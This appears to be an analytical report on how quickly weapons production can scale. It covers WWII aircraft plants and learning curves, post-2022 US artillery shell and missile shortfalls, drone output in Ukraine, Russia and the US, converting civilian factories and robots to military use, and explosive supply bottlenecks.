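Orders from Britain and the American military paid for new plants during 1940 and 1941. In December 1941, the month Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, American factories made 1,400 combat aircraft. That is a rate of almost 17,000 a year, about twice Germany's output in 1941. The much higher output of 1942 and 1943 therefore depended on more than a year of peacetime preparation.

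Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan shows how long the preparation could take. It built the B-24, a four-engined bomber that Consolidated already made in San Diego. When the Ford executive Charles Sorensen visited Consolidated, he saw workers fitting each aircraft together "as a tailor would cut and fit a suit of clothes". Ford planned to make standard parts on heavy presses and assemble the bombers on a moving line, as it did with cars.

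Construction began in the spring of 1941, and the first complete bomber left the line in the autumn of 1942. By the end of that year the plant had finished only a few dozen. Workers were hard to find and keep, partly because there was little housing nearby. The air force also kept changing the design, and each change could mean remaking expensive steel dies. In 1944 the plant reached more than 400 bombers a month, or more than one every two hours, day and night. Getting from an empty site to full production took about three years, even with a leading manufacturer in charge and the government paying.

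### Learning curves

The fall in hours at Junkers follows a pattern that the engineer Theodore Wright described in 1936 for American aircraft. Each time the total number of aircraft built doubles, the work needed for the next one falls by about the same percentage. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives the general form, which for labour is:

h = h₁ × z^(−α)

Here h is the hours needed to build the latest aircraft, h₁ is the hours for the first, and z is the number built so far. Each doubling of z reduces the hours per aircraft by a fraction 1 − 2^(−α), so a saving of 20 percent corresponds to an α of about 0.32.

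If the first bomber takes 100,000 hours of labor, the second takes 80,000 and the fourth 64,000. After ten doublings, the 1,024th takes 100,000 × 0.8^10, or about 10,700 hours, a cut of 89 percent. But each doubling requires twice as many aircraft as the one before. A plant that builds 100 a month needs one month to raise its total from 100 to 200, and ten months to raise it from 1,000 to 2,000.

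Learning therefore can't produce an industrial explosion by itself. If the number of workers is fixed, monthly output is proportional to z^α. Solving for z shows that monthly output grows in proportion to the plant's age raised to the power 0.47. It rises about 39 percent during the second year, then takes two more years to rise another 39 percent. Faster growth requires more workers or, in an automated plant, more robots.

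*Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) notes that Wright's figures covered labour costs specifically. Other costs can fall too, though often more slowly. At Junkers, the labour cost of each Ju 88 fell by 60 percent between the 1940/41 and 1942/43 accounting years, while the cost of materials fell by 29 percent. If robots made labour almost free, the slower fall in material costs would matter more.

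It is also hard to prove that experience causes the savings. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when production grows exponentially, learning from experience looks almost the same as steady improvement over time. Wartime governments also gave more orders to factories they expected to perform well, so productive plants gained more experience partly because they were already productive.

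Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, avoids this problem by using monthly records from American aircraft plants. The military chose between bombers, fighters and transports mainly for strategic reasons, so when commanders suddenly needed more bombers, each bomber plant tended to receive more orders, however efficient it was. Ilzetzki isolates this part of a plant's demand by using output at all the other plants making the same type of aircraft.

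An extra 1 percent of demand raised a plant's output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was about 60 percent larger in plants that had been using their equipment most intensively at the start of the war. Under pressure, these plants were more likely to adopt assembly-line methods. They also sent more work to subcontractors and did better at limiting absenteeism. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". Nearly all the plants were working harder than in peacetime, so the comparison is between busy and very busy factories.

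The finding suggests that industrial capacity is less fixed than the number of factories and workers would imply. Between the start of 1942 and the wartime peak, working hours and floor space in the aircraft industry grew about 2.5-fold, while the number of aircraft produced grew about 3.5-fold. Each unit of labour and space therefore yielded roughly 40 percent more aircraft, and the aircraft were also getting heavier. Most of the increase still came from adding workers and buildings.

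### Without the labour limit

Labour was a central constraint in all three countries. American metalworking produced 3.8 times as much in 1944 as in 1929, with 2.3 times as many workers. German firms often had too few workers to run second and third shifts. In the typical American aircraft plant, equipment use peaked in late 1942 at 52 percent of what full shifts around the clock would have achieved. With enough parts and materials, robots could have nearly doubled output from the same buildings and tools.

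Automated factories might also improve faster. Junkers became much more efficient even though it lost between a fifth and a third of its employees each year. Budraß and colleagues conclude that managers did most of the learning, by improving how the plant worked. Boeing's bomber plant in Seattle reached its peak efficiency with mostly inexperienced workers. AI could copy such improvements to every similar factory at once. In 1940, two firms that joined the Ju 88 programme late started out far less efficient than Junkers, even though Junkers shared its methods with them. Copying software might have closed much of that gap, but the firms would still have needed time to install machines and fix faults in them.

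Equipment would then become a tighter limit. American investigators estimated that by the end of the war German industry had more machine tools per worker than American industry. A country short of workers can't use all its machine tools. A country with plenty of robots could use them all, but it would then have to make more tools before it could make more weapons.

Materials and lead times could also hold back automated factories. American synthetic rubber production grew more than fourfold a year during the war, but Denain and Rivière note that the industry still took four years to build from almost nothing. Ilzetzki finds that about nine months passed between spending on new aircraft plants and using the extra floor space. That is between the six-month and one-year building lags that Binder tests, which gives those assumptions some support for ordinary factories. Willow Run was still far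 from full production when its building was finished, partly because of design changes that robots would not have prevented.

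## Why has output of shells and missiles risen so slowly since 2022?

American factories made about 14,000 large artillery shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and about 36,000 a month in March 2026. Output doubled about every three years, while the main combatants in the Second World War doubled their output of aircraft and tanks every one to two years. The comparison is a little unfair, because the United States never put its economy on a war footing for Ukraine. But Congress paid for a large expansion, and the Army still fell far short of its own targets.

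### Shells fired and shells made

The 155 mm shell is the standard round for NATO's heavy guns. *A year of war*, a magazine report from the war's first winter, gives a Ukrainian estimate that Russia was firing about 20,000 shells and rockets a day. Ukraine was firing 5,000 to 6,000 a day, about as many as a small NATO country used to buy in a year. As its Soviet-made ammunition ran out, Ukraine came to depend on Western shells, and according to Task & Purpose it used about 8,000 of the main American type a day. At that rate, a year of American production at the 2022 level would last three weeks. European factories made perhaps 300,000 shells a year, enough for another five weeks.

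The Pentagon planned to produce 100,000 shells a month in 2025 (Slayton, *Pentagon plans to produce 100,000 artillery shells a month in 2025*), but the date has slipped repeatedly.

| Date | Shells a month | Army's forecast at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 14,000 | none |
| November 2023 | 28,000 | 60,000 by summer 2024, 100,000 by the end of 2025 |
| Late summer 2024 | 40,000 | 100,000 by December 2025 |
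| July 2025 | 40,000 | 100,000 by mid-2026 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | 100,000 by December 2028 |

The first doubling of Army artillery production took less than two years, close to the wartime pace. Hurd (2023), in *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production*, credits new buildings, new equipment and better automation at existing plants. Minadeo (2025), in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*, later found that output had not changed in nearly a year, although the Army's acquisition chief had expected more than 55,000 shells a month by the end of summer 2024, according to Inside Defense.

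The March 2026 figure comes from the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog. Output may have fallen since 2025, or the inspector general may have counted differently. The figure of 36,000 is exactly what the two Pennsylvania plants that make shell bodies produced, excluding the Canadian plant that also makes them. The Army's latest plan implies the 2028 date and relies on new suppliers for the last 9,000 shells a month.

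The European Union promised Ukraine a million shells in the year to March 2024 and delivered about half of them on time. Naked Capitalism (2024) republished a report that the EU had also missed its target for production capacity by more than half. The EU then aimed for a capacity of 2 million shells a year by the end of 2025. Capacity is what plants could make with enough orders and explosives, so actual output can be much lower.

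Russia has made far more shells than the West. American Affairs' *No Solvency, No Security*, an essay by an employee of the arms company Anduril, gives 4.5 million rounds a year for Russia and 1.3 million for the United States and Europe together. These numbers match a 2024 estimate by the consultancy Bain, which counted refurbished Russian shells as well as new ones. RUSI analysts put Russia's planned production of new shells that year at about 2.1 million, including 800,000 of a smaller calibre. If both estimates are right, refurbished shells and other types made up more than half of the Russian total, but new shells alone still exceeded Western output. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in 2025 that North Korea had sent Russia another 6.5 million rounds since 2023, and that deliveries had more than halved that year as North Korean stocks ran down.

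### From steel bar to finished shell

At the Scranton Army Ammunition Plant in Pennsylvania, a saw cuts steel bars into pieces weighing 52 kilograms. Stars and Stripes (2023) and Hansen (2020), in *Scranton Army Ammunition Plant Manufactures and Ships Large-Caliber Ammunition Metal Parts*, describe most of what follows:

1. **Forging.** A robot loads each piece into a furnace, then feeds it to presses that pierce the softened steel and stretch it into a tube.
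2. **Cooling.** Inspectors measure the tube while it is hot, leave it on a conveyor for four hours, and measure it again.
3. **Shaping.** Machine tools cut the tube. Equipment then reheats its tip to about 800°C in 15 seconds and presses it into a nose, as Whipple (2024) shows in *Nosing Process at Scranton Army Ammunition Plant*.
4. **Hardening.** A second furnace and rapid cooling give the steel the properties that make it burst into small fragments.
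5. **Inspection.** One machine uses ultrasound to look for flaws, and inspectors check every stage. An Army depot tests a sample from each batch before the plant ships the rest.
6. **Filling.** A plant in Iowa or Arkansas fills the body with explosive, lets it set and packs the shell. The gun crew later adds a fuse and a separate propelling charge.

About 300 people made 11,000 shell bodies a month at Scranton in 2023. At that rate, 100,000 a month would take fewer than 3,000 people, so a shortage of workers can't explain much of the shortfall.

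The inspector general found that metal shell bodies were delaying production, according to Army Times (2026). Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the output of each plant.

| Plant making shell bodies | March 2026, per month | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 10,000 | 15,000 |
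| Mesquite, Texas | 0 | 30,000 |

The Scranton plant fell short because it had trouble upgrading its equipment. Fixing the metal plants might only move the bottleneck elsewhere. In October 2025 the Army's armaments chief told Breaking Defense (2025) that the bottleneck was now propelling charges, because a key ingredient had to come from abroad. A year later, Peck (2026) reported concern that the government's only plant for howitzer barrels could not keep up, in *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand*.

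### Two automated shell plants

The Army expected the Mesquite plant to show what automation could do. Robot arms there move hot steel between machines, and automated carts carry parts. The Army has paid $533 million for the plant, which ProPublica reports has not produced any usable shells.

The plant's main new machine squeezes and rolls a spinning tube into shape. Repkon, a Turkish company, had designed the production line for an older shell made of different steel and had never used it to make the newer one. The Army chose Repkon's line because it was available sooner than traditional equipment, and ordered three without first requiring General Dynamics, the contractor, to show that one worked.

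Former workers told ProPublica that the machine often cracked the steel, and that a press misshaped nearly every shell even after they pounded it with a sledgehammer. They said the robots also caught fire, smashed into equipment and dropped hunks of steel. General Dynamics calls this account a mischaracterization. If the workers are right, better robots would have helped only a little, because they would still have fed steel to machines that ruined it.

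Bloomberg Government's *General Dynamics Will Spend $200 Million to Reboot Ammo Plant* (2026) reports that General Dynamics is ending its partnership with Repkon and replacing most of the plant's equipment with traditional machines like Scranton's. A start-up called Deterrence is to add AI. General Dynamics expects to begin production in 2027, and the Army now plans on 20,000 shells a month from the plant.

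Automation seems to have worked better in Camden, Arkansas, where General Dynamics opened a shell-filling plant in April 2025, two years after construction began. *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production* (Urbaniak, 2025) quotes an Army contracting officer who saw machines doing the work with very few operators. General Dynamics had never filled this type of shell before, so inexperience alone doesn't explain its failure in Texas. Urbaniak, who writes for the Army, gives the planned output of 50,000 shells a month but not the actual output.

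The Army expects that Camden and other new plants will let it fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027 (Altman 2026, *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*). This added capacity won't raise output until the plants that make the metal parts catch up.

### Inside a guided missile

A guided missile has many more parts than a shell, so production can stop at more points. Its solid rocket motor is a casing packed with propellant, which the maker has to mix, cast, cure and check for cracks. Its seeker contains the sensors and chips that find the target. Technicians then assemble the missile, partly by hand, and test it on specialized equipment that takes a long time to build.

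*Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) recounts that the Pentagon ordered replacement Stingers, which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, within 20 days of receiving the money in May 2022. But the United States had not bought a Stinger for 18 years. Suppliers no longer sold some of the seeker's parts, so engineers had to redesign the seeker. Rocket motors were scarce, and most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. The Pentagon and the manufacturer expected the first new missiles to be delivered in mid-2026 at the earliest.

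Loidolt compares the Stinger with three other weapons sent to Ukraine.

| Weapon | Purchases before the war | Production, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger | no American purchases for 18 years | stalled |
| Javelin anti-tank missile | barely enough to keep the line open | up 14% |
| GMLRS guided rocket | over 26,000, including foreign orders, in 2017–21 | up 40% |
| PAC-3 MSE Patriot interceptor | over 1,000 in 2015–21 | more than doubled |

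Loidolt concludes that earlier purchases determined which weapons could be produced faster. Steady orders had kept suppliers working and exposed problems in time to fix them. The manufacturer of GMLRS had stocked up on chips that were going out of production and was already adding a second motor supplier. Patriot's manufacturer had begun expanding its factory in 2019. Four weapons are a small sample, and the Army may have bought more of the weapons it already considered important. Still, the Stinger and Javelin had ample emergency funding, so a lack of money after the invasion can't explain why they lagged.

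Small suppliers cause many of the delays. Loidolt cites an official review from the 2010s of 35 munitions, in which 98 percent of the critical parts made by lower-level suppliers each had only one source. *The missile supply chain crisis in numbers*, by the consultancy AlixPartners, counts over 100 points where one supplier's failure could stop production. According to SpaceNews' *Missile production push runs into solid rocket motor bottleneck*, nearly every major American missile depends on solid rocket motors, and two companies dominate their production. One of them says in SpaceNews' *Northrop Grumman says industry ready to scale solid rocket production* that it could expand if the government offered longer contracts. The company would profit from such contracts, but Loidolt's comparison supports its claim.

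### Orders and budgets

CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* gives these explanations:

- The war with Iran used up a large share of several important missiles.
- After the Cold War, the Pentagon planned for short regional wars that needed fewer munitions.
- In 1993 it told arms companies to merge or diversify. The number of prime contractors, which sell directly to the Pentagon, fell from 51 to 5, and the survivors kept little spare capacity.
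- The armed services prefer to spend money on ships and aircraft, which serve for 30 years, than on missiles that sit in a bunker.
- Earlier fighting in the Middle East had already reduced stocks.
- Ukraine received some of the same weapons, though this matters for only a few types.

Post-Cold War planning, mergers and budget habits help explain slow production as well as low stocks. CSIS says munitions take two to four years to arrive after the Pentagon signs a contract, so current deliveries reflect budgets from before fiscal year 2024. Mark Cancian, a CSIS analyst, told Fox News that manufacturers might need four or five years to complete new orders.

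Budgets have also been erratic. US Air Force spending on missiles rose from $2.2 billion in 2021 to $6 billion in 2024, then fell to $3.7 billion in 2026 (*Pentagon Plans Major Boost in Spending and Research on Mass-Producing Munitions*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The plan for 2027 is $11.4 billion. A supplier that built a factory for the 2024 orders would have had idle machines two years later. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to its needs (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

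The government is now offering longer commitments. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* lists agreements of up to seven years and their production targets:

| Missile | Recent output a year | Planned output a year | Contract announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | about 600 | 2,000 by 2030 | up to $58.6 billion |
| THAAD interceptor | 96 | 400 | up to $35 billion |
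| Tomahawk cruise missile | no figure | more than 1,000 | $22.9 billion |

Even if everything goes to plan, Patriot production will double only every two to three years. In August, 92 percent of the Patriot interceptors requested for 2027 still depended on a spending bill that Congress had not passed.

### Which delays could robots shorten?

Robots could help most by working nights and weekends. The Army's basic measure of missile capacity assumes one eight-hour shift, five days a week, which is 40 of the week's 168 hours. Running the same equipment around the clock, all week, could produce about four times as much if it never needed maintenance and suppliers kept up. The gain would be smaller at plants that already run extra shifts.

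Machining and inspection could also become faster. Before the war, Scranton cut the labour needed to switch a forging press between products from 18–24 hours to 2–4. Some steps, such as the four hours of cooling, would take just as long with robots, but they need not limit output because a longer conveyor can cool more shells at once.

Parts shortages are harder to solve with automation. DefenseScoop (2026) describes workers on a hypersonic missile programme borrowing parts from other missiles' kits and sometimes taking missiles apart again. A robot could do this work at any hour, but the programme would still have to wait for the same supplier. AI might design a substitute for a discontinued chip in days, and robots might build a second motor factory, but engineers would then have to test the results. A government can lose a lot of time by ordering equipment before anyone has proved that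 it works, as happened at Mesquite.

Automation might make it cheaper to keep factories ready between wars. Companies avoid spare capacity partly because idle workers are expensive, and the workers they dismiss take their skills with them. An automated Stinger line could have stood idle for 18 years without the loss of assembly skills, but somebody would have had to pay for it, and some of the missile's chips would still have gone out of production.

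So far, the Pentagon has sought faster deliveries mainly by ordering simpler weapons. In May 2026 it signed an agreement for low-cost cruise missiles, and it expects Anduril to deliver the first 1,000 in 2027. A Tomahawk, by comparison, takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. Anduril has not yet shown that it can meet that schedule, and the Army was just as confident in its forecasts for shells.

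## Could car and electronics factories be turned to making drones and munitions?

Specialist arms plants have expanded slowly, but most manufacturing capacity lies outside them. A small attack drone consists mainly of plastic, motors, a battery, a camera and circuit boards, which civilian factories already make in enormous numbers. Feldmann and Keselman (2025), in *Factories First*, estimate that Chinese civilian manufacturers could retool in under a year to build a billion armed drones annually, without slowing the rest of China's economy. Feldmann, a founder of manufacturing companies, and Keselman, a lecturer at MIT's business school, want Congress to spend $25–30 billion on small American drones over five years.

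Urbanski repeats the figure in a commentary for RUSI, but says China's civilian drone factories could reach it by themselves. That is a much stronger claim than the original estimate, which also relies on makers of batteries, circuit boards and other goods.

### A billion drones, part by part

Feldmann and Keselman estimate the burden at less than 1 percent of China's assembly capacity and less than 5 percent of its battery output. But their detailed figures are for American industry, so the Chinese shares are hard to check. The table combines the American figures with world output from Denain and Rivière, and assumes four motors and one camera per drone.

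| Part or task | Needed for a billion drones | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic for airframes | 1 billion pounds | American output of 130 billion pounds | 0.8% |
| Batteries | 250 million kWh | world output of about 2 billion kWh | 12.5% |
| Cameras | 1 billion | world output of about 7 billion | 14% |
| Assembly | 10 billion parts | 300 billion parts in American cars | 3.3% |
| Motors | 4 billion | no total | unknown |
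| Circuit boards | at least 1 billion | no total | unknown |

The claim that a billion drones would use less than 5 percent of China's battery output looks wrong. At 250 watt-hours per drone, it would be true only if China made over 5 billion kWh of batteries a year, more than twice what Denain and Rivière give for the whole world. If China makes three-quarters of the world's batteries, the share is about 17 percent. The same battery capacity would supply about 4 million electric cars, so the effect on the car industry would certainly be noticeable.

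Feldmann and Keselman also put the share for assembly in the United States at about 1 percent, but their own numbers give 3.3 percent. China builds roughly three times as many cars, so its share is about 1 percent. In this comparison, however, a drone's motors count as a single part, while a car is counted as 30,000 components. If a drone has 50 parts to fit, the Chinese share rises to more than 5 percent.

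They describe automated machines that can each make five million motor components. If that is a year's output, four billion motors would require 800 machines for each type of component, which is a large but plausible number. They think American firms could set up a fully domestic motor line within 12 months, at about $30 a motor. The motors' magnets may be harder to get. They don't say how many circuit boards each drone needs, only that America's share of world circuit board production has fallen from 30 percent to about 4 percent.

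Even with these corrections, a billion drones would use a modest share of the world's capacity for most components. The one-year timetable is harder to believe. The world made about 16 million drones in 2025, so reaching a billion in a year would mean doubling output every two months. Denain and Rivière think a billion a year worldwide would be hard even by the end of 2030, mainly because of propellers. Feldmann and Keselman themselves expect an all-out American effort to raise annual output to a million drones after 12 months, ten million in the third year and 100 million in the fifth.

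Their parts list also has no warhead. The Pentagon runs a separate competition for warheads, and *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones* (Terrill, 2026) lists five winners, including the missile maker Northrop Grumman. At one kilogram of explosive per drone, a billion drones a year would need a million tonnes.

Testing a billion drones a year for one minute each would take only about 9,000 full-time inspectors. Storing them would be harder, because batteries age and the enemy may learn to jam their radios. An army that used the drones as fast as factories made them would have to move and launch 2.7 million a day. Ukraine has about 80,000 people in drone operations and makes about 10 million drones a year. At that ratio, a billion drones a year would need 8 million people, roughly four times China's active armed forces. Drones that find their own targets would need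 far fewer people.

### What Ukraine, Russia and the United States have built

Ukraine has come closest to this kind of growth. It made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). Output therefore doubled about every ten months, which matches the growth rate in Binder's main case for an automated economy, though Ukraine used human workers and imported parts. In July 2026 Zelenskyy said the country was making 10 million a year and wanted to reach 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026).

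Other estimates for 2026 are similar. Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's drone programme, told Mike Stone of Reuters that Ukraine would make six to seven million first-person-view (FPV) attack drones. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* quotes a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament who puts the number at eight to nine million.

A lack of money limited Ukraine's drone production more than a lack of factory space did. Janes reported in June 2025 that the country could make about eight million uncrewed systems a year but could not afford to. In the first nine months or so of 2026, drone deliveries to the defence ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. The ministry partly credits foreign funding, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). Some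 of Ukraine's recent growth may therefore have come from using idle capacity, and growth from that source ends once the capacity is fully used.

Most figures for Russian drone production come from Ukrainian officials. The Kyiv Independent reported that Russia planned to make 2 million FPV drones and 30,000 long-range and decoy drones in 2025. Russia seems to have exceeded both targets. RUSI counted more than 50,000 Shaheds fired that year, and Ukraine's General Staff says Russia plans to make over 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than it made in 2025.

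Russia's 2026 order for long-range drones is more than 100,000, according to *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026). This fits the 10,000 a month reported in NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*. Leaked Russian documents covered in *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) suggest a lower figure. They describe a carbon-fibre plant that could supply 28,000 more Shahed-type bodies a year by 2029. That would be a 78 percent increase, which implies that current output is only about 36,000 a year, though the documents may use an old baseline or cover only some models.

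The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme is much smaller. By mid-2026, suppliers had delivered fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 FPV drones in its first round of orders. Deliveries had reached 13,440 by 25 August, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). By then the deadline had passed, and only three of the eleven companies had finished delivering. A shortage of motors, batteries, chips and sensors that met American rules against Chinese components probably caused the delays.

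Those rules are getting stricter. The second round bans Chinese motors, which Metz thinks were in the vast majority of drones from an earlier phase. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the second round and more than 200,000 in all by 2027. Ukraine makes 200,000 FPV drones in about 12 days. The American plan has shrunk since the U.S. Army published *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025), and the target price for the final phase has risen from $2,300 to about $3,000.

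Larger American totals can mislead. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) describes systems delivered to US forces in the Middle East, of which more than 24,000 were for stopping drones and only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones.

### Converting a factory

Ukraine, Russia and the United States did not get their drones mainly by converting car plants. Ukraine has more than 160 companies making FPV drones, many of which began as workshops. Russia added new halls to its Shahed factory at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, which uses Chinese parts (Zoria, 2026, *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles*). In the United States, the companies that did best in the first round were mostly specialist drone makers, according to DroneLife (2026).

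The car industry has shown some interest. Rheinmetall, a German maker of weapons and car parts, said in 2025 that it would switch two of its car-parts plants mainly to defence work. Renault confirmed in January 2026 that it would help the French defence firm Turgis Gaillard build drones. Neither plan involves converting a car assembly line to make millions of drones.

Denain and Rivière report that Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, took 8 to 10 months to refit from petrol to electric vehicles. Ford was replacing one car with another, so it could keep many of its suppliers and much of its workers' experience. A drone maker would have no use for the presses that stamp car doors or the robots that weld car bodies. It would need small workbenches or light automated lines, which it could install in a warehouse.

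The car industry's suppliers are a better fit than its assembly plants. Feldmann and Keselman suggest using them to make moulded frames, precision metal parts and camera modules. A supplier would still need new moulds, new cutting programs and some retraining for its workers, which takes time even in a country with plenty of industry. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, attributes the heavy losses of Ukraine's drone makers in the first year of the invasion partly to their inexperience with large-scale production.

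Military customers also do their own checks. In August, all the drones that three of the American suppliers had delivered were still awaiting inspection, because of either faulty components or bureaucracy. A converted plant would also need to get flight software and a radio link from someone else, since a maker of dashboards or door handles is unlikely to have them.

### Fast-changing drones and slow-changing plants

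A carmaker recovers the cost of its tooling by building the same model for years. Urbanski contrasts this with Ukraine, where drone makers have cut the time between designs to weeks. American suppliers revise their designs weekly or monthly, according to Senate testimony by Owen West, who heads the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Only 24 percent of drones in the first American trials flew 10 kilometres, but about six months later all 11 models in the long-distance tests flew 15. A plant that had spent those months tooling up for the first designs would have been ready to mass-produce drones that mostly didn't work well enough. Frequent design changes caused similar trouble at Willow Run.

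Electronics factories can adapt faster than car factories. The machines that place chips on circuit boards are programmable, so a factory can often switch to a new board by loading different parts and a new program. Car suppliers could concentrate on the drone parts that change least, such as frames and motors, and leave the radios and software to smaller firms.

Larger drones suit big factories better because their designs last longer. Even so, UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* reports that Russia took about two and a half years to go from experimental jet drones to making 3,000 a month. Another UNITED24 Media article, *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled*, gives 2,000 a month. At either rate, Russia could build tens of thousands a year. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and wants to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's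 *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

Guided missiles are much harder for civilian factories to make. A car plant has no equipment for mixing and casting rocket propellant, and it would be a dangerous place to install any. Few civilian products contain anything like a missile's seeker. An army can accept frequent failures in cheap drones, but not in expensive missiles. If half of a batch of $2,000 drones don't work, the army wastes $2,000 for each one that does. The same failure rate in Patriot interceptors would waste more than $3 million for each one that worked, and might let an incoming missile through. Makers therefore test missiles much more thoroughly than drones.

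Civilian suppliers could still make missile casings, wiring and simple electronics, but this would not ease the shortage of rocket motors. Simple cruise missiles and jet drones are partly suited to civilian production, since some of them can use commercial engines and electronics.

### A robot workforce as a latent army

A government might convert civilian robots as well as factories. *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026), from RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, argues that an economy run by general-purpose robots would have tens of millions of them, more than any human army in history. A warehouse robot could get new software in an afternoon and start guarding a base or carrying supplies. RethinkX notes that armies have already put weapons on commercial robot dogs, but accepts that general-purpose robots would need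 weapons, tougher construction and secure communications before they could fight.

The British Army's purchase of more than 100,000 civilian horses within about two weeks in August 1914 is a precedent for putting civilian robots to military use. But horses could already walk through mud, while a future robot workforce would mostly be built for flat floors, dry rooms and regular charging. Software can't make a joint waterproof or keep a battery going through a winter night. Even Ukraine's purpose-built ground robots get stuck on rough terrain.

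Dependence on communications is another weakness. A robot that relies on a data centre for some of its computing may work well in a warehouse but stop when an enemy jams its connection. To keep working, it would need enough computing power on board, which a civilian buyer might not pay for.

A cyber attack on the maker's update system might also stop army and factory robots on the same day. The danger is greatest for a country that imports its robots from a likely opponent, and Chinese companies currently make nearly all the world's humanoids. Such a country could have millions of robots it can't trust in a war. Keeping the software under national control and requiring a physical key for updates would reduce the risk, but governments would have to require both measures before the robots went on sale.

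Robots at the front also can't do their old jobs. In Forethought's example, a robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year. If an army sends it into battle and loses it, the economy must pay for a replacement and goes without $20,000 of work for every month the job stays empty. For the same $100,000, the army could have bought 50 attack drones at $2,000 each. The loss compounds if the robot was building other robots.

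Civilian robots would probably be more useful behind the front. They could fit warheads and batteries to drones, load trucks and perhaps do simple repairs. They could also move from shops and restaurants into arms factories, as workers did in the Second World War. Robots doing these jobs would need little armour and could use wired connections, which would be hard to jam. The country would lose some civilian services, but its weapons output could rise without a long wait for new robots, provided the arms factories had enough machine tools and parts.

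## Would explosives, magnets or other inputs limit automated weapons production?

Robots could assemble attack drones from parts that civilian factories already make, but explosives come from a small number of specialized chemical plants, many of them old. Drone and robot motors also need magnets that come almost entirely from China. An automated arms industry could run short of both explosives and magnets long before it ran short of steel or plastic.

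### What energetics do

Weapons use energetics for three main purposes. The main charge, usually TNT or a mixture containing the stronger explosive RDX, does the damage. It detonates, meaning the reaction crosses it faster than sound, at about 6,900 metres a second in TNT and 8,750 in RDX, according to the Modern War Institute. Gun propellant burns without detonating, and its gas pushes a shell out of the barrel. Its main ingredient is nitrocellulose, which chemical plants make from cotton or wood fibre. A rocket motor burns for longer and has to carry its own oxygen, usually in the salt ammonium perchlorate.

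Main-charge explosives, gun propellant and rocket propellant each need their own ingredients and equipment, so a plant that makes one generally can't switch to another. A shell needs a main charge and gun propellant, while a guided missile needs a main charge and rocket propellant. Of the three materials, a battery-powered attack drone needs only the main charge.

### TNT and RDX

The United States stopped making TNT in 1986, apart from a brief restart in 2005. Defense News (2026) reports that Europe had seven major TNT plants at the end of the Cold War and now has one, which Nitro-Chem runs in Poland. The plant makes 10,000 tonnes a year. Euronews (2025) describes a contract under which 18,000 tonnes will go to the American military over three years, or about 60 percent of the plant's output.

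All American-made RDX comes from the Holston Army Ammunition Plant in Tennessee, which also makes a related explosive, HMX. The Modern War Institute puts national RDX capacity at about 54,000 tonnes a year in 1980 and Holston's output at under 3,200 tonnes in 2006. Capacity is now about 3,600 tonnes and due to rise to 6,800, according to *America's Munitions Bottleneck Is Becoming A National Security Problem* (2026). The Army wants to more than double output by July 2028, according to Minadeo's *New Army report details foreign reliance in energetics supply chain* (2025), but the defence analyst Bryan Clark told Minadeo that this was unlikely.

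The table lists the main additions. Some of the dates and capacities come from Defence Blog's *U.S. Army commits $404M to build its first TNT plant*, Reuters' *Polish TNT producer Nitro-Chem plans expansion to UK with BAE Systems* and IMPO's *Nitradyn Wins Pentagon Contract to Build Explosives Factory in Kentucky*.

| Plant | Product | Extra tonnes a year | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham, Kentucky (Repkon USA) | TNT | no figure | February 2029 |
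| Bydgoszcz, Poland (Nitro-Chem) | TNT | about 10,000 | 2029–30 |
| Sweden (Swebal) | TNT | over 4,000 | 2028 |
| Britain (Nitro-Chem and BAE Systems) | TNT | 2,000 | no date |
| Holston, Tennessee | RDX | about 3,200 | July 2028 |
| Graham, Kentucky (Nitradyn) | IMX-104, a mixture containing RDX | about 3,600 | end of 2030 |
| Biysk, Russia | RDX | about 6,000 | no date |

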